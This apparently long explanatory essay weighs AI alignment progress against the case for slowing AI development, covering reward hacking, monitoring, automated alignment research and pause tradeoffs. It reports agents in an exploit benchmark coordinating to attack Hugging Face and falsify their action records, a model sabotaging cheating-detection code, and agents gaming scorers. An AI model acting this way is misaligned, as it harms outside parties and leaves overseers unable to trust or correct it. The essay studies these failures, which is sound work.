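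At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also started doing things nobody had trained it to do, such as cooperating with imaginary criminals and pretending to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with human feedback made it behave well in conversations but left much of its misbehaviour in agentic tasks, so a developer that tested only conversations might have thought the problem was solved.

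The simplest remedy was to add a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. They argue that when a model has learned to treat cheating as wrong, rewarding it for cheating also trains it to be the kind of AI that does wrong. When the prompt permits cheating, the reward is less likely to have this effect, much as a person can bluff at poker without becoming a liar elsewhere.

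Preventing the cheating altogether also prevented the wider misalignment. It has a commercial benefit too, because customers want programs that work rather than programs that only appear to pass their tests, so the same fix improves both safety and usefulness. Adding one line to a prompt is a second defence against the cheating that gets through. It takes almost no effort and doesn't require a developer to find every flaw in its tests first.

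OpenAI's experiments with the chain of thought showed that punishing the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to hide it. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative. When a monitor flags an attempt to cheat, training changes only a separate set of weights, which the developer removes at the end. In small models with simple monitors, this could remove even kinds of cheating the monitors had missed, while the models still learned the intended task.

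Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on realistic situations that called for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. This supports David Dalrymple's view that good and bad traits come in bundles, and is a reason to think capable models could be well aligned, provided developers reward the right things.

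### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents cheating on a test took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. Tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened after some of the agents found a way to communicate. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR.

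Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared system, and turned that system into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, gave one another assignments, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to learn something for the group. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

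The agents had already worked out the secret answers to their tasks, but they didn't use them because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the answers legitimately. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented, as far as the investigators know. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

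Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised it was outside their task but joined in anyway. Their goal was trivial, a passing score rather than power over people, but they still broke into another company's systems. Their ability made the misalignment worse, because together they did things that none of them could have done alone. In a smaller incident of the same kind, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible exercise, and the model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems from the open internet.

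OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The attack is therefore weak evidence about how released models would behave, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also part of the tests. Amodei notes that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

The agents started the main message board on the evening of 8 July and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July. Activity dropped after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but the investigators don't know why those runs ended, so the drop doesn't show that anyone had noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July, 13 days after the first message on the board. OpenAI later halted some of its training and extended its monitoring.

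Wijk and colleagues found it difficult to work out what had happened, even while working inside OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the activity was missing from the data.

### Low risk because of limited ability

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

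This matters for the argument about slowing down because, if limited ability is what keeps the risk low, making models more capable removes that protection, and something else has to replace it in time. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing evidence that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

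METR did not conclude that the models were dangerously misaligned. The models may be as well aligned as Leike's audits suggest, but METR's review implies that those audits can't yet justify relying on alignment alone.

### When people can no longer check the work

Optimists and pessimists can agree on all of these measurements and still expect different things from much stronger models. Nearly all the evidence comes from work that people, or tools they trust, can check. How models will behave on work that neither can check depends on why they have been behaving better.

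*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a system doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and nobody could have seen the difference until the coin was moved.

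A language model could similarly learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which would look like good behaviour whenever the grader was watching closely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research tested for this by giving models contrasting beliefs about what the grader would reward and measuring how far their behaviour followed those beliefs. They compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a long run of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, reward-seeking increased with training, even though visible misbehaviour has been falling in frontier models generally.

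Since that run left out safety training, a finished model might not be as inclined to please its grader. But the result does show that one of the main ways of making models more capable can also make their motives worse.

A small calculation shows why a good trend could reverse. Suppose training rewards Larch whenever a checker accepts its program. An honest attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the checker catches a cheating attempt with probability *q*. Honesty earns more reward on average as long as:

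*p* > 1 − *q*

On short programs, Larch succeeds honestly 90% of the time and the checker catches 95% of its cheating, so the average reward is 0.9 for honest work and 0.05 for cheating. On very long programs, Larch succeeds honestly 30% of the time and the checker catches only half of its cheating, so the average reward is 0.3 for honest work and 0.5 for cheating. The training method that taught Larch to be honest would start teaching it to cheat, and the developer might record the undetected cheating as a large improvement in performance.

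The optimists have two good replies. First, a more capable Larch would succeed honestly more often, and developers can use other AI systems to check its work, so both *p* and *q* could rise as the tasks got harder. Transformer describes approaches in which weaker but trusted models monitor stronger ones. Second, a model that earlier training had made honest might not try cheating at all, and so would never discover that cheating was rewarded. The results on beneficial traits give this some support.

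The replies depend on checkers improving as fast as the models they check. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than humans, and says nobody has yet seen how well current methods will work on them. Amodei expects trouble to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it will then have many more ways to hide what it does. Yudkowsky's argument about a first critical attempt is an extreme version of the same worry.

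Hubinger's team studies part of the problem in advance by deliberately building misaligned models, known as model organisms, and testing which methods find and fix the fault. Because the researchers know what fault they put in, they can tell whether a method has worked even when an ordinary developer couldn't. These experiments are probably the best available substitute for observing future models, but a deliberate fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

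Greater capability may also make existing alignment tests less reliable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that more capable models seem more aware of their situation, and that models' recognition of tests has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Anthropic found only a small effect of this kind in Opus 4.5. If the effect grows, alignment scores could keep rising with capability after alignment itself had stopped improving.

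## Can AI do alignment research fast enough?

Nobody yet knows how to check the work of AI systems much more capable than people. To get help with this, many alignment researchers hope to build AI systems that are good at alignment research, check their work, and have them align their successors. For this to succeed without a slowdown, AI has to speed up alignment research about as much as it speeds up everything else, and people have to notice when the systems' research is wrong.

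### From superalignment to "AI for AI safety"

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a huge scale to work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then and gave it four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

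In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike's 2026 version of the plan, the AI only needs to match people at alignment research and be more trustworthy than they are. People could still follow its work, because alignment research is their own field. Leike argues that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, an AI researcher of the same ability can too. That may be true, but it leaves open how long either would take.

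Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In the other, developers use AI they can trust to improve safety, which lets them trust the next, stronger system. Carlsmith hopes developers can spend a long time in a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to help enormously with safety but not to overpower humanity. If the first loop runs faster, they will leave the sweet spot before the safety work is finished. His plan therefore includes slowing AI development.

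*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a chain. People first confirm that one AI agent isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. That agent then helps them align a slightly stronger agent and estimate how likely the new agent is to be safe. The second agent does the same for a third, and people do less of the research each time. In a long chain, each step must be very reliable. If each of ten assessments had an independent 95% chance of being right (an invented figure), all ten would be right only about 60% of the time.

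### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic has run some of the most direct tests of AI as an alignment researcher. In an April 2026 experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This imitates the problem of people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Both models were small, and their task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers scored each training method by how much of the performance gap it recovered:

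gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit answers for scoring without limit, which probably inflated the result somewhat.

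The agents' methods did less well in other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they hadn't drawn out enough of the larger model's own knowledge, so a better attempt might work.

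The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they could change the answer to one test question, resubmit everything, and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On the programming data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked instead of learning to judge them.

### Ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the newer Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and share the result with the others. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

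The best methods closed from 26% (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults the researchers tackled. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal. But the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and learned from the results, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues see the experiment more as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine than as a contest.

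In another test, a weaker model aligned a stronger one, which is the central step of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also had a score to aim for, which covered only the ten faults.

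The researchers have since retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The new title fits the evidence better, because the agents had a goal only once someone had found a fault and built a test for it.

### Choosing what to try

Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, a skill researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill on eight AI research tasks. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts set the standard.

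Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

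These tasks had a quick and reliable score, which alignment research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no truly new ideas. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have required any.

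Models did worse when they had to judge alignment research itself. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models preferred the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers, using 92 pairs of proposals. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

Epoch AI has found similar weaknesses in larger tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

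*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious flaw in a system meant to judge research. But they are improving quickly. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's grading criteria, compared with 65% for the leading models in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) a month earlier.

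### How much AI speeds up one developer

Despite these weaknesses, AI is already speeding up the development of more capable models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that Anthropic's progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

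They stress that this is much more significant than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, so a company whose staff get twice as much done doesn't necessarily advance twice as fast. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. OpenAI's superalignment team was due to finish its work the same year.

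The 1.7 is a rough figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a smaller experiment, provides some support. Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight. But the experiment compared two models on one task, so it can't show how much either one speeds up a whole company.

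Comparable figures for alignment research are scarce. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a team's output is proportional to its size, those tools made the team about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. The poll took place a year before METR's estimate and measured the value of labour, not the speed of progress, so it can't show whether AI helps alignment research less than capabilities research.

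### Work that has to happen in order

In 2022, Nate Soares distinguished research that many people can do in parallel from research that has to happen in sequence. A hundred researchers can test a hundred training methods at once, but if each idea depends on understanding the one before it, adding researchers may not help much. Soares thought alignment needed more of this sequential work than capabilities did. A discovery that advanced both could therefore make things worse, because it would bring powerful AI closer and leave less time for the sequential work.

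Anthropic's agents worked on problems well suited to parallel research. They could test hundreds of methods because each took only half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues warn that some harder faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows why this matters:

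overall speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If AI can't speed up a share *s* of the work but makes the rest *k* times faster, the whole goes 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster. As an invented example, suppose AI can't speed up 20% of alignment work but makes the rest ten times faster. Alignment work as a whole then goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. If AI can't speed up only 10% of capability work and makes the rest ten times faster too, capability work goes about 5.3 times faster.

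| Share that AI can't speed up | Overall speed-up if the rest goes ten times faster | Overall speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would need ten years without AI's help to build a superintelligent successor and seven to learn how to align it. Alignment would be ready three years before the successor. If AI makes capability work 5.3 times faster and alignment work 3.6 times faster, the successor takes about 1.9 years and alignment takes slightly longer, so alignment is no longer ready first.

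With the shares reversed, alignment would take 1.3 years and the successor 2.8, so alignment would finish about a year and a half earlier. This could happen because frontier capability research depends on very large training runs that take a long time no matter who designs them, while some alignment experiments need only a small model. AI can also speed up sequential work if it thinks faster than people. Developers can also favor alignment, for example by using a new model for safety work before capability research, as Anthropic does during its waiting period.

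*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop capability progress from accelerating further. If that remains true, the share of capability work that is hard to speed up with AI may be small.

Different values of that share are consistent with the 1.7-fold speed-up. The formula gives 1.7 if 10% of the work can't be sped up and the rest goes 1.8 times faster, but also if 40% can't be sped up and the rest goes 3.2 times faster. To find out which is closer, researchers could record how much time alignment and capability projects spend waiting for earlier results, and how much of that time AI saves. They could also run randomised experiments on whole projects of both kinds, using the same AI models, and measure how much sooner the projects finish with twice as many agents.

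### Errors that nobody notices

The formula assumes that faster research is equally reliable, but a convincing wrong answer about alignment could be worse than no answer. Researchers can usually test whether a model has become more capable, but they can't safely give a very powerful AI control of something dangerous to see whether it behaves. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results mean.

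Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems doing alignment research could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but catastrophically wrong, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes.

Suppose three studies of Larch each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If they share one mistaken assumption, all three could miss it 10% of the time, and a developer who treated them as independent would underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

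People make shared mistakes too. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct themselves, because a developer could deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

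A misaligned AI doing alignment research could also introduce errors deliberately. The model that Anthropic had taught to cheat sometimes tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating. A misaligned AI might also be subtler, choosing a slightly weaker test or leaving out an awkward result.

Leike replies that researchers have already found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment. Where they haven't, he says, AI systems could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. He also says decisions requiring taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking their agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have.

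Monitoring can catch some cheating. In the experiment on ten faults, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a confirmed case of cheating.

These replies are good for research that people can score or understand, but weaker for other research. Repeating an experiment helps rule out luck, but not a mistaken assumption that every repetition shares. A commenter on Leike's post adds that people make small judgements throughout a project, such as what to plot and which results to flag, so they can't all be checked separately. The 2.4% also counts only the cheating that the monitors found, and Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying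 hard to avoid detection.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible approaches. Developers could train agents on research that people can check, then work out whether the agents' good judgement carries over to research that people can't check. Or they could break a difficult judgement into parts that are easier to check, though they would still need a way to combine the parts when their errors may be related.

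### Anthropic's change of priorities

People can also check an AI that does research by examining its internal activity, which doesn't require trusting what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully explain neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how those parts produce a model's behaviour. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

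Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is working better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and because investigators want to know why some models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

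The change suggests that Anthropic's team doesn't expect a full explanation of neural networks soon enough to meet its most urgent needs. Faster AI progress may have contributed, but it probably isn't the whole reason. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change by December 2025 (Nanda, Engels et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025), before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

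## What extra time would buy and what it would cost

If powerful AI systems may arrive before anyone knows how to align them, delaying them would give researchers more time to learn how. But people would also wait longer for the benefits of AI, and a badly designed delay could add to the danger. Slowing down is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk enough to outweigh both drawbacks.

### Ways to use the time

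Alignment research is the obvious use, and Dario Amodei would spend an extra year or two on it. Carlsmith discusses several uses in an appendix to his essay on restraint, and they need very different amounts of time:

- Human researchers could work on alignment, though a hard version of the problem could take them a very long time.
- AI systems could do most of the research. This should be quicker, but the rules of the slowdown would have to allow access to capable models and enough computing to run them.
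- Scientists could try to make people more intelligent, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would first have to develop the method, and the enhanced people would then have to do the research at the speed of a biological brain.
- Scientists could try to copy human brains into software. The copies could think fast and work in large numbers, but by one estimate fewer than 500 people work directly on the technology.
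- Governments could prepare for other effects of AI, or improve the inspections that hold the slowdown together.

Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research is the most promising approach, partly because he doubts that governments could keep up a pause for decades. A two-year delay could therefore be valuable to someone who trusts AI to do the research, but almost useless to someone waiting for smarter people to do it.

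### Early time and late time

A year spent studying today's models may be worth less than a year spent just before AI becomes dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expects a "safety windfall" once such a system exists but before its developer deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing at its design, and could use it to help with safety research.

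One of his scenarios shows how large the difference could be. Before AGI exists, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by 5% of its current level each year. Afterwards, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% for five years. If the risk starts at 20%, the first 1.3 years after AGI cut it to about 10.5%, while the same time before AGI would cut it to 18.7%. The next five years lower it only to about 8%. He assumes these rates, so the scenario illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

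Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it. But they would have to recognise when to pause. They might miss the chance if they misjudged how dangerous a system was, or if AI was improving itself so fast that the right moment lasted only a few weeks.

Carlsmith mentions one reason to pause earlier, which is that a later pause may happen in a more dangerous world as AI spreads the ability to make biological weapons.

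### How far the risk might fall

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the chance of an AI takeover under five levels of political will. (The fifth is Plan E.)

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperate internationally | About ten years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading company uses up its own lead | Two to nine months |
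| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing | Little, if any |
| E | Almost nobody | Little, if any |

He put the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plan A provides ten years, but it also includes heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in capabilities, so the reduction of nearly seven percentage points per year can't be credited to time alone. A company that gained ten years and used them to develop new products would presumably not get the risk down to 7%.

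The estimates are also one researcher's judgement. David Dalrymple puts the chance of extinction below 5%, so he would expect even a perfect delay to reduce it by less than five percentage points.

### Why progress might jump after a pause

Some opponents of a pause think it would create an overhang, a build-up of unused resources that lets AI leap forward when the pause ends. Suppose governments forbid anyone to train a model more capable than Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, for two years. The argument then goes as follows:

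1. Chip makers keep producing more and better chips.
2. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, using small experiments that the ban allows.
3. The ban ends, and developers use all the new chips and ideas at once.
4. The next model is far more capable than Larch, and nobody has studied anything in between.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms have been halving the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, each chip becomes eight times as useful in two years. If Larch's developer also had twice as many chips, its next training run could be equivalent to using 16 times as much computing as Larch's did.

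The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early version of this case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). A wiki entry, *Nora Belrose*, summarises her fear as a takeoff too fast for anyone to research. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* also predicts a "winter" for alignment research during the pause itself, in which false ideas become orthodoxy because there are no new models to test them on. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, since today's agents misbehave in ways that researchers could study for years.

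Even a full overhang needn't bring dangerous AI sooner. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the worry that capabilities will grow very fast after a pause until they return to their previous trend. Suppose Larch's developer would have built one new generation a year, but instead pauses for two years and builds three in the third. The third generation arrives when it would have anyway. Researchers have gained two years with Larch but lost nearly all their time with its first two successors. If time with later models is worth more than time with earlier ones, the pause has left them worse off.

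The same post looked for overhangs in other technologies and concluded there were none, though a comment on it gives land speed records as a partial exception. The lack of clear examples is some reason to doubt the overhang argument, but it is hard to find another technology that people stopped developing while its main ingredients kept improving as fast as AI's have.

Chips and algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause. Developers would have less reason to buy chips for training, and Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if fewer people work on capabilities and those who do have less computing power for experiments.

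A pause can also end in stages. Carlsmith prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability, so that Larch's developer would have to show that a model twice as powerful was safe before building one 16 times as powerful. Regulators could lower the limit on computing as algorithms improved. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause that collapses or has an end date and no plan for what follows, but a much weaker one to a pause that ends in stages.

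### Losing the lead

A country that slows down alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose the US lead over China is nine months, the middle of Amodei's range of six to twelve months. If US developers worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept their current pace, the lead would shrink to three months. If US developers stopped for the year, they would end up three months behind.

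Secret projects could catch up too, though more slowly. If algorithms keep improving at the rate above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. AI that does research could shorten these times. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling chips could be reasonably confident of preventing disaster for at least a few years, but probably not for decades.

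He also thinks people who worry about AI safety are often too reluctant to admit that slowing down could help authoritarian governments, which might use AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance. An agreement could in principle hold everyone at their current level. But resuming development would probably require showing secrets to international inspectors. The leading country would expect those secrets to reach its rivals, and any leak would help illegal projects catch up sooner.

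Still, having a rival doesn't always make racing the best choice. In an example of Carlsmith's, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But if neither races, the risk is only 10%, and a country that started racing would raise it to 50%. Both might then prefer to hold back, as long as each believed in the danger and expected the other to hold back too.

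### The power to enforce a pause

Within one country, a regulator can stop a company from building a dangerous model without controlling any powerful AI itself, just as the US aviation regulator certifies planes without making them. Carlsmith is therefore fairly relaxed about domestic rules. But no neutral body has that kind of authority over the United States and China. Countries might have to merge their AI projects, or a single country might use military supremacy, perhaps gained through AI, to impose the rules on everyone else. Either arrangement could give very few people enormous power.

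Enforcement becomes more dangerous as enforcers have to monitor more. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms, they would need surveillance that Carlsmith considers much scarier than checks on chips and data centres. Belrose thinks enforcing a global pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny, even if the pause worked.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing their decisions and setting an expiry date for their powers. He also points out that unrestrained AI development could concentrate power in a company or a government, so a pause might reduce this risk as well as increase it. A company that slows down by choice creates no new enforcer, but how long it can wait depends on its competitors.

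Bostrom lists several other ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight. A temporary ban could also become permanent if people postponed the launch each time the date arrived. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that pauses and moratoria are a political mistake even for people who accept that the risks are real. He criticises, among others, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of data centres.

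### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that if they survived its launch they would stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 more years averages out to 42 years, which is more than 40.

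When waiting is possible, the question becomes how long to wait. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay, in years, is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln( *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) )

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the answer is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

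| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The best delay is short when safety work progresses very fast, because the work is soon finished. It is often also short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

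Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's annual death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, is too high. It would mean about 205 million deaths next year, but the real number is about 62 million, or roughly 0.75% of the population. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the lower rate increases the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but eight months is probably too short.

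Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about besides their own well-being. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss.

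In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he doesn't necessarily endorse considering only people alive today, but wants to work out what follows from that view. He argues that governments already give far more weight to living citizens than to people in the distant future. One commenter asks why the main model leaves out the chance that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify waiting longer.

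### A break-even calculation

A simpler calculation shows how much safety a delay has to buy. Suppose that delaying AI by a year costs 20 million lives that it would have saved, in a world of 8.2 billion people. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than:

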